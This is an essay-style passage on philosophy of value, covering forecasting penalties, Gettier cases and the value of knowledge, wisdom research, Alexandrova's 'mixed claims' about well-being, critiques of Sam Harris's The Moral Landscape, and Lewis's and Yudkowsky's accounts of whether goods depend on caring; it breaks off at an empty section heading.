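The right-hand side shows that her expected penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when she reports exactly 0.7. It rises to 0.30 if she exaggerates and says that rain is certain, and to 0.25 if she hedges and says 0.5. The penalty therefore gives her a reason to be honest about how confident she is.

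But she can get a much lower penalty by choosing easier questions. If she answers only questions on which she is 99% sure, and says so, her expected penalty is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099, less than a twentieth of what it was. She could get an excellent score by forecasting every day that it won't snow in the Sahara. To prevent this, judges can set everyone the same questions or give more weight to the important ones, but they must then decide which questions are important, which the Brier penalty doesn't measure.

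### Why knowledge might be better than true belief

A lucky guess can be correct, but we wouldn't usually call it knowledge. For a long time, philosophers tended to analyse knowledge as justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has good enough reasons to believe it.

Edmund Gettier showed in a 1963 paper that these conditions are not enough. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge.

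To exclude such cases, Conee adds a fourth condition, that the justification must be related to the truth in the proper way and not by accident. The proper way is difficult to specify. Hurka suggests that the facts that make a belief true must help to explain why the person is justified in believing it. Smith's belief is true because of the coins in his own pocket, but his evidence came from the coins in Jones's. Philosophers have found counterexamples to most repairs of this kind, so they still don't agree on a definition of knowledge. The disputed cases are unusual, though, and a hospital can normally find out whether a nurse knows a patient's blood group.

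Another question is why knowledge is worth more than a belief that is merely true. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as a man who knows the way. He then compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which were supposed to run away unless tied down. A man who has worked out why his opinion is correct is less likely to give it up, whereas someone who only guessed may turn back when the road bends unexpectedly. This is an advantage of knowledge, but if all we want is for the traveller to keep his true belief, stubbornness may serve him just as well.

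Reliabilists hold, roughly, that a person knows something if her belief is true and she formed it in a way that usually leads to true beliefs, such as looking at something close up in good light. This view is attractive partly because we can test a method by seeing how often it gets things right. However, it makes it harder to answer Plato's question of why knowledge is more valuable than true belief. Linda Zagzebski compares a true belief to a good cup of espresso, which tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. If reliable methods are valuable only because they lead to truth, they seem to add nothing once a person has the truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* explains, some philosophers therefore reject the premise of Plato's question and claim that the value of true belief "swamps" the value of knowledge.

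In 2009, the reliabilist Alvin Goldman and his co-author Erik Olsson replied that someone with a reliable method can expect to form more true beliefs in future, just as the owner of a good espresso machine can expect more good coffee. This explains why a patient whose doctor guessed the right antibiotic might choose a different doctor next time, although she recovered as quickly as she would have if the doctor had known. But it doesn't explain why knowledge would be better than a lucky true belief for someone who will never use the method again.

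Virtue-based answers explain the extra value of knowledge over mere true belief by looking at the person who has it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes a view on which knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from exercising an intellectual virtue. Some philosophers take these virtues to be abilities such as good memory and eyesight, and others take them to be character traits such as carefulness and open-mindedness. Ernest Sosa compares knowing to archery. An archer who hits the target through skill has achieved something, unlike one whose arrow hits it because of a gust of wind. If achievements are good in themselves, and knowledge is an achievement, then knowledge is better than a lucky true belief.

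Jennifer Lackey objects that people often gain knowledge without achieving much. A visitor to Chicago who asks a stranger the way to a famous building comes to know where it is, but the stranger deserves most of the credit. Olsson (2011) reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that doubts are mounting about whether the virtue-based answer can succeed. The archery comparison also brings back the problem of trivial truths, because memorizing 1,000 phone numbers is quite an achievement for Ben but still seems rather pointless.

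Hurka answers Plato's question using Moore's principle of organic unities. He thinks truth and justification each give a belief some value, but that the two together are worth more when the truth helps to explain the justification. This avoids the espresso problem, because it doesn't treat justification as only a means to truth. It also fits the common feeling that Smith is missing something. But it offers little to persuade someone who doesn't already think that knowledge is better than true belief.

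### What philosophers mean by wisdom

A person can know a great deal and still live foolishly, so wisdom must require more than a large amount of knowledge. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates questions politicians, poets and craftsmen who have a reputation for wisdom, and concludes that he is wiser than they are only because he doesn't think he knows what he doesn't know. Recognizing one's own ignorance is easy to accept as part of wisdom, because it requires hardly any view of how to live. But it can't be all of wisdom, because someone can know that he is ignorant and still have no idea how to live.

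Aristotle distinguished theoretical wisdom, the understanding of the highest and most difficult subjects, from practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. He reports that people called Thales and Anaxagoras theoretically but not practically wise, because they knew remarkable things without knowing what was good for them. Today most people who call someone wise mean something closer to practical wisdom.

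In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick described practical wisdom as what a person needs to understand in order to live well, deal with life's central problems and avoid its dangers. This includes knowing which goals matter most, how to reach them, and what they must accept.

To apply Nozick's definition of wisdom, we need a view about which goals matter. Suppose a successful surgeon gives up her career to enter a convent, where she will be less happy. Finnis, who counts religion among the basic goods, might think her wise, while a hedonist would probably think her foolish. They could disagree even if they both accepted Nozick's definition and agreed about her income, her moods and her reasons. Doctors who disagree about whether a patient has osteoporosis can agree on a cut-off and measure her bone density, but there is no obvious equivalent test for wisdom.

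Philosophers also disagree about whether a wise person has to live well or only know how to. Dennis Whitcomb argues that a wise person could become deeply depressed, live badly as a result, and still be the best person to ask for advice. A similar question is whether wisdom requires good aims. Mephistopheles, the devil in the Faust story, seems to understand very well what makes a human life good, and he uses this to ruin people. If we call him cunning rather than wise, we are including morality in the definition of wisdom.

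### Measuring wisdom

Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin began trying to measure wisdom in the 1980s. They defined it as expert knowledge about the conduct and meaning of life. In their studies, participants think aloud about a stranger's problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters then score each transcript from 1 to 7 on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, knowledge of how to handle problems, attention to the circumstances of the person's life, recognition that people have different values, and awareness of uncertainty.

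Participants score low if they say only that no 15-year-old should ever marry. They score higher if they say it is usually a bad idea but consider whether the girl is terminally ill, has just lost her parents or lives in another culture.

Very high scores were rare in these studies. Age made little difference between about 25 and 75. Clinical psychologists did better than people in other professions, and people whom others had nominated as wise did about as well as the psychologists. In 1996 Ursula Staudinger and Baltes found that participants scored almost one standard deviation higher if they discussed the problem with someone they knew and then thought about it alone before answering. Imagining such a conversation helped about as much.

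The Berlin raters don't have to decide whether the girl should marry, so they need less of a view about how to live than someone applying Nozick's definition, but they still need some view. A grandmother who is certain, for excellent reasons, that the girl should wait may lose points for showing little interest in other people's values. Someone could reasonably object that wisdom sometimes consists in seeing that a question has only one acceptable answer. The researchers also score what people say and not how they live, so high scorers might give excellent advice to strangers and ignore it themselves.

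The sociologist Monika Ardelt argued in 2004 that the Berlin researchers were measuring intellectual knowledge about wisdom rather than finding wise people. Her questionnaire asks about people's desire to understand life, their ability to see things from other perspectives, and their compassion. By including compassion, she made the view of how to live more explicit. One difficulty with a questionnaire is that a wise person may describe herself more modestly than a fool would.

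People can also be wiser in one situation than another. In 2014 Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked people in long-term relationships to imagine either that their own partner had cheated on them or that a friend's partner had cheated on the friend. Those who thought about the friend were more likely to recognise the limits of what they knew and to consider other perspectives. This difference disappeared when people thought about their own problem as an outsider would. If these results are typical, a single wisdom score may depend more on which problem a person was given than on how wise she is.

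Ardelt and Grossmann later worked with other wisdom researchers to find what their definitions had in common. In *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), they proposed a two-part model of wisdom. One part is a way of thinking, in which a person considers different viewpoints, recognises the limits of her knowledge and adapts to the situation. The other is a set of moral aspirations, including balancing her interests against other people's, seeking the truth and feeling a shared humanity with others.

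On this model, Mephistopheles is not wise, however well he understands Faust. The model therefore contains a much fuller view of how to live than the Berlin criteria do, though it doesn't specify how to balance one person's interests against another's. A complete egoist would reject the moral part entirely. The researchers' agreement lets them compare their results, but it isn't evidence that the egoist is wrong.

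Later studies support parts of the model. Maksim Rudnev, Grossmann and many colleagues (2024) asked about 2,700 people in 12 countries to compare wise and unwise people, and themselves, on 19 characteristics. The answers fell into two broad dimensions that were similar across cultures. One was being reflective, such as thinking before acting, and the other was being aware of other people's feelings and caring about them. Participants thought the wisest people were high on both. This suggests that Western psychologists aren't the only people who think wisdom combines careful thought with concern for others. But it is evidence about whom people call wise, and people can be wrong about who is wise, just as they can be wrong about who is healthy.

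Mengxi Dong, Nic Weststrate and Marc Fournier (2023) combined the results of three decades of research and found that people who scored higher on wisdom tended to report greater well-being, whether researchers measured wisdom with questionnaires or by rating people's performance. This correlation doesn't establish that wisdom is good for people, because part of it may come from overlap between the questions. Some wisdom questionnaires ask whether people have learned from hard experiences, and some well-being questionnaires ask whether they have grown as a person. Someone who says yes to one will probably say yes to the other.

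## Finding the value judgments in factual claims about health and well-being

Before researchers can study wisdom, happiness or healthy bones, someone has to decide what these words mean. That decision can be easy to overlook once the results appear. Alexandrova gives the example "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being," taken from a 2008 book on public policy by the psychologist Ed Diener and several colleagues. The claim, if true, reports a fact, but it also depends on a view about what makes a life go well, even though it sounds as purely factual as a claim about rainfall.

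### Reading a claim one term at a time

A reader can find the value judgments in a claim like this by testing each important term. If two people who have seen all the same evidence could still disagree about whether the term applies, because they disagree about what is good or bad, its definition contains a value judgment. It is then worth asking who made that judgment and whether other people could reasonably reject it.

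Two people might disagree about whether a detour to drop off a child at school is part of a commute, but they could settle this by convention without discussing what is good. "Long" requires a cut-off, though researchers can avoid choosing one by reporting results for journeys of every length. "Associated with" is a statistical term. The claim that "commuting lowers well-being" is causal and needs more evidence, since people with long commutes may have been gloomier to begin with. Whether commuting has this effect may be hard to find out, but it is still a question of fact.

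Whether a person counts as doing well depends partly on how "well-being" is defined. Suppose Ruth drives 90 minutes to work each way so that her children can live near their grandparents. She is bored and irritable in the car but says she is very satisfied with her life. Two researchers could agree about her moods and her answers and still disagree about whether she is doing well, because one thinks well-being is feeling good and the other thinks it is being satisfied with one's life. Some psychologists would use a third definition, flourishing, and would ask about her relationships, competence and sense of meaning.

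A researcher might choose a satisfaction question because she believes that well-being consists in satisfaction. If she uses it because everyone in her field does, the founders of the field made that judgment for her. Alexandrova thinks the claim depends on a value judgment either way. Ruth or a hedonist could reject that judgment.

We can also use this procedure to find value judgments in less obvious places. "Unemployment lowers well-being" contains one in "well-being" and another in "unemployment", because being unemployed means being out of work involuntarily. If a man turns down a job two hours from his home, whether he is involuntarily out of work depends partly on how far it is fair to expect him to travel. "Living in East Saint Louis harms health" contains a value judgment if we use the World Health Organization's definition of health, but not if we use Boorse's and he is right that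 it is value-free.

### Alexandrova's mixed claims

Alexandrova calls such statements mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment about the nature of that variable. Prudential judgments, which are about what is good for a person, matter most in research on well-being. "Long commutes are associated with higher blood pressure" is not mixed, because blood pressure can be defined without deciding what is good for people. A preference for simple theories does not make a claim mixed either, because simplicity is a scientific value and not one of the four kinds she lists.

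Values can affect research on commuting in many other ways. A psychologist might value knowledge for its own sake, or study commuting because she thinks traffic is an important problem. Ethical rules would stop her from forcing volunteers to drive for four hours a day. If two theories fitted her data equally well, her politics might incline her towards one of them. She might accept weaker evidence for a warning about a serious danger, or falsify her results because she wanted the city to build a railway. Alexandrova argues that even if none of this happened, the psychologist would still need a definition of well-being.

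Uwe Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, doubts that mixed claims bring values into science in a new way. Psychologists who study life satisfaction instead of happiness are choosing which phenomenon to study, and philosophers of science had already discussed how values set research agendas. Alexandrova shows that someone can have moral reasons to study well-being without making mixed claims, but Peters points out that this doesn't show that the values behind mixed claims do more than set an agenda.

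He seems right that choosing what to measure is part of setting an agenda, but calling what is measured "well-being" is a further step. Two psychologists could both study life satisfaction, one because she thinks it is what makes a life go well and the other because he finds it a curious attitude. They would have the same agenda, but only the first would have a reason to report her results as findings about well-being.

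Alexandrova worries about two mistakes researchers can make at this step. The first, which she calls imposition, is using a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. If economists measure a nation's well-being only by the balance of its citizens' feelings, citizens who also care about trust, kindness or justice can fairly object. The second, inattention, is failing to notice that they have made a value judgment. She reports that an economist at the British Treasury told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis is simply what "evaluation" means.

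### Restating the claims as conditionals

Nagel hoped that scientists could estimate how far something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. Alexandrova suggests that the natural way to do this is to turn every mixed claim into a conditional. If T is the value-laden term, O is a way of measuring it and C is the causal or statistical finding, scientists would assert only

if T is O, then C.

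The commuting claim then becomes "If well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Someone who thinks life satisfaction has little to do with well-being can accept this.

The restatement makes clear what evidence we need. The women in the Texas study enjoyed commuting alone much less than socialising with friends. This finding only weakly supports a version of the claim about feelings, because it compares activities and not people with long and short commutes. It does not support the version about satisfaction, since someone like Ruth can have a dull drive and still be satisfied with her life.

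The restatement doesn't seem to lose any factual information, but we can no longer infer that long commutes are bad for people. To draw that conclusion from the conditional, we also need the premise that well-being is life satisfaction, or at least that life satisfaction is an important part of it. A transport minister deciding whether to pay for faster trains needs that premise as much as she needs the data.

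Alexandrova objects that the value judgment has only moved, because researchers still have to decide which definition to put after the "if". They could use the definition accepted by the community they study, but its members will disagree. They could try every definition, but there are too many, including religious ones on which well-being is knowledge of God. Peters replies that researchers could use the majority's definition, report how many people accept each one, or choose a definition simply because nobody has yet used it to study commuting. These are good replies, because a researcher can find out how commuting affects life satisfaction without deciding whether life satisfaction is well-being.

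Alexandrova's argument about expertise is harder to answer. She thinks that leaving values to philosophers or voters would waste what scientists learn about values from their research. For example, developmental psychologists believe that secure attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions. Value judgments also come up throughout a study. Researchers on child well-being may have to distinguish healthy from unhealthy involvement by parents.

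Peters answers that philosophers and officials would be doing their job badly if they ignored what the psychologists knew. But then psychologists would still be using their research to advise people about what is good for children, which is much of what Alexandrova wanted. The remaining dispute is whether this advice is part of science. Peters himself says that we can see defining a concept as either part of science or a step before it, and that choosing between these views takes a value judgment about what "science" should mean.

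The restatement works well for the commuting claim, but less well for a claim such as "long commutes harm children by reducing healthy parental involvement", which would need one "if" for what is good for children and another for what makes involvement healthy. Readers are also likely to forget the "if", and newspapers are likely to leave it out. It is often simpler to avoid the word "well-being" and write "Long commutes are associated with lower life satisfaction."

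Alexandrova has heard scientists defend themselves by saying that they only study what correlates with people's experiences. In a post called *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she replies that publishing research is a public act. If a psychologist announces that happy workers are more productive, employers may use her research to find miserable workers and fire them. This is a good reason for the psychologist to think about how people will use her results, but it would apply equally if she had never mentioned well-being.

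Peters thinks conditionals would prevent both inattention and imposition. They should certainly help with inattention, but they help less with imposition. If economists studied only feelings, citizens who cared about other things would learn nothing about those things, even if the economists stated every finding as a conditional. Peters grants that studying only feelings could be morally wrong but denies that it would make the findings less objective. He seems right, because citizens can complain that researchers ignored their values without claiming that the results are false or biased.

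### Making the judgments in the open

Alexandrova wants to keep mixed claims in science but proposes three conditions for treating them as objective. Researchers should state their value judgments, check whether their findings depend on those judgments, and consult the people concerned if so.

Researchers may need only one sentence in a paper to state the value judgment, such as "In this study we assume that well-being consists in a favourable ratio of positive to negative emotions." This is harder when they have no definition. Some indices of child well-being combine infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. These are meant only as indicators, but the researchers often don't say what they think child well-being is. Alexandrova thinks they should be able to say this at least in outline.

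The next condition is to look for disagreement and see whether it matters. If long commutes made people feel worse, made them less satisfied and damaged their friendships, then people with very different views of well-being could all accept that long commutes lower it. Other claims depend much more on how well-being is defined. For example, divorced women in the Texas group had lower well-being than married women if well-being is life satisfaction, but not if it is feeling good during the day.

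When the definition makes a difference, Alexandrova wants researchers to consult the people their work will affect. Her example is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which between 2010 and 2012 asked the public what its measure of national well-being should include. It published its proposals and asked whether they were complete and struck the right balance between objective and subjective measures. The final measure included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, as well as life expectancy and educational achievement. Alexandrova would go further and have researchers, philosophers, officials and a representative sample of the people affected discuss the options together. She admits that this would be expensive and might not work.

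Alexandrova and Fabian, in *Democratising Measurement*, distinguish consulting people from merely claiming to respect their views. Economists sometimes call life satisfaction the most democratic measure because it lets people judge their lives by their own standards. But they haven't asked people whether satisfaction fairly represents how their lives are going. Ruth might say it doesn't, because she would be satisfied with almost anything that kept her children near their grandparents.

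Even a well-run consultation can reach the wrong answer. A majority could vote to leave loneliness out of the definition of well-being, and lonely people might be no better off. Alexandrova doesn't claim that well-being is whatever people say it is. What she calls procedural objectivity is a reason to trust how researchers chose a definition, but it doesn't show that the definition is correct. A reason to trust the process is still worth having when a government will act on the results.

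Miguel Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, raises a more technical problem. As with Kahneman's ratings of moments, we can add and subtract scores only if the steps on the scale are equal. Early scales of earthquake intensity did not meet this requirement. One ranked earthquakes in ten levels, by signs ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic", and there was no reason to think that the increase from level 3 to 5 equaled the increase from 7 to 9. Ohnesorge argues that seismologists eventually found a proper scale by setting aside what mattered to the people affected. If finding even one good scale is that hard, we can't assume that every community will get one that fits its own values.

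This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a single well-being score for each community. It is less serious for Alexandrova's three conditions, because a community can decide that loneliness matters and then count how many people are lonely, without combining that number with anything else. As Ohnesorge notes, it is already doubtful whether existing measures of well-being have equal steps.

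### Harris's comparison of morality with medicine

The American writer Sam Harris thinks that critics make too much of the value judgment behind a science of well-being. His book *The Moral Landscape* has the subtitle *How Science Can Determine Human Values*. Harris (2011), in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, summarises its argument roughly as follows:

1. Morality and values depend on conscious minds, and specifically on the fact that minds can experience well-being and suffering.
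2. Minds and their states are part of nature and obey its laws.
3. So there are right and wrong answers to moral questions, and science could in principle find them.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. A taste for chocolate ice cream also depends on conscious minds that obey the laws of nature. Harris agrees, and says science could explain why some people prefer chocolate to vanilla. But this would not show that anyone ought to prefer chocolate. The two premises imply only that there are facts about what causes well-being and suffering. To reach the conclusion, Harris also needs the premise that an action or a society is good to the extent that it promotes the well-being of conscious creatures.

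He thinks a science of morality can presuppose this premise, just as medicine presupposes that health is worth having. He doesn't claim to have discovered it by experiment. He defends the comparison by restating three common objections to his view, with "health" in place of "well-being" and "medicine" in place of "morality".

One objection is that nobody can define or measure well-being precisely. Harris replies that health is also a loose concept covering hundreds of variables. A man who can jump only 30 inches is not ill, but a professional basketball player who could jump 40 inches last week and only 30 today should probably see a doctor. Even though health is loosely defined, doctors can tell that someone with smallpox is unhealthy.

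Another objection is that science can't persuade someone who doesn't care about well-being. Harris answers that some people reject medicine too, and doctors don't change their view of disease to accommodate them. The remaining objection, which he calls the Value Problem, is that science gives us no reason to value well-being. He replies that science also gives us no reason to value health, evidence or logic, but nobody thinks this makes medicine or physics unscientific.

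### Two objections to the comparison

The physicist Sean Carroll accepts that morality is like medicine but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Morality, Health, and Science*, a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, he says that in medicine people first decide what they mean by "healthy" and then use science to bring it about. Some might define health as whatever maximises life expectancy, while others might accept fewer years for a better quality of life. No experiment could show which definition was right, and Carroll thinks this would be true even if everyone agreed on one. He adds in a comment that if he defined death as the greatest state of health, people might think he was crazy but could not prove him wrong by experiment.

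One reader replied that by this standard physics isn't a science, because somebody had to define "force". This is a fair reply to part of what Carroll says. Someone who uses "health" to mean death is talking about something else, just like someone who uses "force" to mean colour. But Carroll is also talking about goals, and defining "health" doesn't settle how much pain is worth accepting for another year of life. Physicists could give the word "force" to some other quantity, translate their old results and carry on, but a hospital that began to aim at longer lives regardless of quality would treat its patients differently.

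Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy at Georgia State University, made a different objection in a prize essay. Harris had offered $2,000 for the best criticism of his book in under 1,000 words, and $20,000 for one that changed his mind. More than 400 people entered, and the philosopher Russell Blackford chose Born's essay. The essay and Blackford's report appear in *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (Harris, 2014).

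Born argues that neither of Harris's comparisons works. Scientists have to value logic and evidence, but this doesn't settle in advance which theory of gravity or disease is correct. Harris's premise that well-being is the only thing good in itself, and that we ought to maximise it, already answers the most basic questions in a science of morality. The comparison with medicine fails because it is hard to imagine medicine that doesn't aim at health, whereas many people have thought seriously about morality without believing that well-being is the highest good. A science of morality should therefore have to find out whether they are wrong.

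### Harris's replies to Born

In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, Harris (2014) uses "science" to mean all our efforts to form justified beliefs about the world, including those of historians and plumbers. He thinks readers who say that there are moral truths but that science doesn't discover them disagree with him only about a word. This concedes a good deal to Carroll and Born. If "science" includes philosophy, the claim that science can determine human values is much less surprising than the subtitle of his book suggests.

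Harris's main reply is that every inquiry starts from convictions it can't prove. Physicists, for example, can't justify logic without using it. He thinks it is equally basic that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad and that we should avoid it. Nearly everyone will agree, but much less follows from this than he needs, because people who think that fairness, knowledge or keeping promises matters in itself can agree too.

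Even people who care only about well-being can agree that universal agony is bad and disagree about almost everything else. Suppose one world has ten people with a well-being of 6 each, and another has twenty people with 4 each. The second world has the greater total, 80 compared with 60, but the first has the higher average. Blackford raises the choice between totals and averages in his report on the contest. Harris compares puzzles of this kind to Zeno's paradoxes, which seemed to prove that motion is impossible but never stopped anyone from walking. He is right that they give us no reason to doubt that agony is worse than happiness, but that conviction isn't enough to determine which of the two worlds is better.

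Harris also denies that rival moral theories really conflict. If following Kant's moral principle reliably made everyone miserable, he says, nobody would defend it. If so, misery counts against a moral principle, but other things might too. Harris challenges his critics to name anything worth caring about that could not affect anyone's experience. Real friendship is an example for anyone who thinks that a woman with a real friend has something that a woman with an undetected impostor lacks, even if their experiences are the same.

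Finally, Harris thinks we can translate "should" into plain description. He says "You shouldn't lie" means that lying complicates people's lives, destroys reputations and undermines trust. But a man could believe all of this and still wonder whether he should tell a lie that will make him rich. If the two sentences meant the same thing, his question would make no sense, but it seems to make sense. Harris also says that "should" indicates that some experiences are better than others. This is more plausible, but "better" is as much a value judgment as "should".

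The whole argument therefore depends on the premise that well-being is what makes things good, and the comparison with medicine can't support that premise. The biologist Jerry Coyne, a friend of Harris's, knew of no better moral system but was still unconvinced that well-being is an objective standard. In *Sam Harris and the Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he wrote that it mattered more to find out how to measure well-being and trade off its different forms.

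A field can discover facts about a good that has no exact definition and no single unit, and those facts are true even if some people don't care about them. If long commutes make people lonely, they do so even to people who don't mind being lonely. A science of well-being could be like medicine in this respect, and many of its findings would be mixed claims.

But doctors don't have to believe health is the only thing that matters. A doctor can tell a dancer that another season will ruin her knees, and she can believe him and still decide the season is worth it. He has no medical reason to think she is making a mistake about how to live. Harris wants to use well-being to determine what is good overall, including how much her dancing is worth, and medicine has never used health that way.

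## Asking whether a good would stay good if people stopped caring about it

Suppose everyone stopped caring about health tomorrow. Nobody would want to be well for its own sake, mind being ill, or pity anyone else who was. Would sick people still be sick, and would it still be bad to be sick?

On nearly every definition of health, the answer to the first question can be yes. On Boorse's definition, a failing kidney would still be failing whatever the patient wanted. Wakefield would still find a dysfunction, but he calls it a disorder only if it harms someone, so part of his answer depends on the second question. On Nordenfelt's definition, a woman whose broken hip keeps her out of her home would still be less healthy than before, unless her needs had changed along with her wishes and she could now be reasonably happy anywhere.

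Knowledge gives a similar result. Ana would still know what causes tuberculosis if nobody cared about knowing things. Happiness is a little different because it consists of feelings or attitudes. People can be happy without caring whether they are happy, but if they stopped caring about anything, they would probably lose some of their happiness.

Philosophers disagree much more about whether sickness would still be bad. Illness hurts and keeps people from their work and friends. If people still cared about those things, illness would still be bad because of its effects, so the test has to concern health as an end. Sickness might also be bad even if nobody in the imagined world called it bad, just as people with no word for tuberculosis could still die of it.

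### Lewis's dispositional theory

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (1999) starts from the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value. More exactly, something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

Lewis's definition leaves several terms to explain. According to Nolan's *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021), the theory holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. Parfit's addict would rather not desire his drug, so he doesn't value it. Conditions are ideal when a person is fully acquainted with the thing in imagination. For example, a man who has never been seriously ill would have to imagine in detail months of breathlessness and then getting his strength back, and notice whether he wanted to want health.

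"We" is the least definite term. Someone who calls health a value speaks for nearly everyone if nearly everyone would respond to it in the same way, but Nolan explains that the speaker may be speaking only for himself if people's dispositions differ a great deal.

One attraction of such theories is that they explain why people's judgments about value tend to move them. Michael Smith describes the difficulty in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). Someone who judges that an act is right seems to have a belief about it, and also seems bound to have some motive to do it. But motives require desires, and a belief about the world can normally occur without any particular desire. If her belief is about what she would desire under suitable conditions, it is less surprising that a desire comes with it. For example, if a woman thinks she would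 want to look after her health if she imagined illness properly, but doesn't want to now, she has some reason to think her present state of mind is at fault.

Smith allows for exceptions, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Stocker. People who are tired, apathetic or in despair can believe that a thing is good without wanting it. Suppose an epidemic of depression made the whole world indifferent to health. People might still be disposed to value health if they could imagine it with a clear mind, and if so, Lewis's theory implies that sickness would still be bad. But if people changed so deeply that no amount of imagining would make them want to want health, sickness would no longer be bad in itself, on the theory as stated so far.

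Lewis thought there was no real possibility of our values differing from what we are disposed to value, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to describe a case in detail. In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) describes a woman who cares about keeping her surroundings extremely clean but doubts that this has much value. If she would prefer to be less fussy, Lewis can answer that she doesn't desire to desire a spotless house. The case is harder for him to answer if she is content to be fussy and still thinks cleanliness on that scale doesn't matter much. Svavarsdóttir adds that theology can supply the detail Lewis asked for. A believer might hold that God made people for a purpose that none of them is disposed to value.

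### Fixing the theory to our actual dispositions

Suppose a health minister can either cure a disease for £100 a patient or, for £1 each, give everyone a pill that makes them unable to care about having the disease, however vividly they imagine it. If values depend on whatever dispositions people have at the time, the pill would remove the disease's badness in itself as completely as the cure would. But hardly anyone would accept the pill as a cheaper substitute for the cure.

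A defender of the theory can avoid this result by defining values as what we are *actually* disposed to value, and applying that standard to other possible worlds. We could treat colours the same way. If a chemical in the water made ripe tomatoes look grey to everyone, we might say they were still red, because "red" means the colour that looks red to people as they are now.

Let D(w) be everything that the people in world w would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. The two versions are then:

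- Varying version: x is a value in w if and only if x is in D(w).
- Fixed version: x is a value in w if and only if x is in D(our world).

Health is in D(our world) but not in D(pill world), so on the varying version it is not a value in the pill world. On the fixed version, it is still a value there, and the minister should pay for the cure.

Critics suspect that fixing "value" to our own dispositions only hides the relativism. The people in the pill world could fix the word to theirs. If they were disposed to value quiet but not health, they could say truly, in their language, that health is not a value and would not become one even if everyone cared about it. This wouldn't contradict our own true claim that health is a value and would remain one even if nobody cared, because "value" would refer to different things in the two languages. If we had been disposed to value fevers, we could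 have said truly that fevers would stay good even if everyone stopped caring about them.

On the fixed version, then, anything the speakers happened to value would stay good if people stopped caring about it, so getting this result for health is poor evidence that its goodness has nothing to do with caring. Lewis seems to have been uneasy about this. He denies that his theory implies that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different. But he adds "Not quite", and admits that the theory comes "too close for comfort". Nolan reports that Lewis elsewhere called his view "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

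The charge of relativism is still only partly right. On the fixed version, changing people's minds cannot make sickness harmless, which is an important part of what people mean when they call health objective. Someone who cares about her son's health wants him to be well, not merely for her desire to match his condition, which the pill could achieve by changing the desire. The fixed version gets this right, but it cannot show that people with different dispositions are making a mistake.

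### Yudkowsky's account of fairness and goodness

Yudkowsky offers a different explanation of how things could stay good even if people stopped caring about them. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), he imagines three people finding a pie at the same moment in unclaimed territory. Zaire wants all of it, and Yancy thinks it would be fair for each to have a third. Xannon thinks it would be fair to take everyone's ideas of fairness equally into account.

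Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. Nobody has done more work than anyone else or has a special claim to the pie, so fairness here comes down to dividing it equally:

fair share = 1 pie ÷ 3 people = 1/3 of the pie each.

He calls this sort of rule a logical function, which takes a description of a situation and gives an output. That there are three people and one pie is a physical fact, but it follows by logic that the rule gives each person a third.

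Zaire could complain that Yudkowsky has defined "fair" to suit himself. Yudkowsky answers that he is only doing what mathematicians do when they assume that two different numbers can't have the same successor. Such axioms make clear what the conversation is about. He thinks Xannon's proposal is circular, because if "fair" meant only "what everyone thinks is fair", people would have nothing in particular to think about.

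In more complicated cases, people who disagree about fairness may have misapplied a rule they share or got the facts wrong, for example by thinking that there are two pies. They may also be using the word "fair" for different functions, in which case Yudkowsky thinks they simply want different things.

He extends this account to what is right in general. If the moral law were carved on a stone tablet, someone could carve a new one, but this wouldn't make it right to kill babies. Since he can't imagine any physical change that would make it right, he concludes that rightness is a logical matter. He compares it to the product of two numbers of apples on a table, where one heap has two and the other has three. The product is six, although nobody would find a six by grinding up the table. His argument doesn't fully support his conclusion, because a realist such as Moore could agree that no tablet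 could change what is right without accepting that rightness is a logical function.

The function for rightness would be far more complicated than division. Yudkowsky holds that our sense of rightness is about the things on Frankena's list, such as life, health and knowledge, and not about functions, which nobody had heard of when that sense evolved. In an earlier essay, *The Meaning of Right*, he says that nobody could write down everything "should" stands for. That includes questions such as whether everyone survived and how many people are happy. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so people can be wrong about what they should do even by their own standards.

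Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Clippy that doesn't care about any of this and turns everything it can into paperclips. Clippy works out which actions lead to more paperclips and never considers what is right. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about his own pleasure in elegant proofs. If someone rewired his brain so that he got a thrill from proofs whose words contained many vowels, the same proofs would be elegant as before, but his feeling would be about vowels instead of elegance.

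Yudkowsky can therefore say that sickness would still be bad if everyone stopped caring about health. The function we now use to judge what is better would give the same answer about a sick child, even though nobody would be using it. He also says it is *really* better to protect life than to make paperclips, because "better" refers to the function that ranks life above paperclips.

### Whether caring is part of what "right" means

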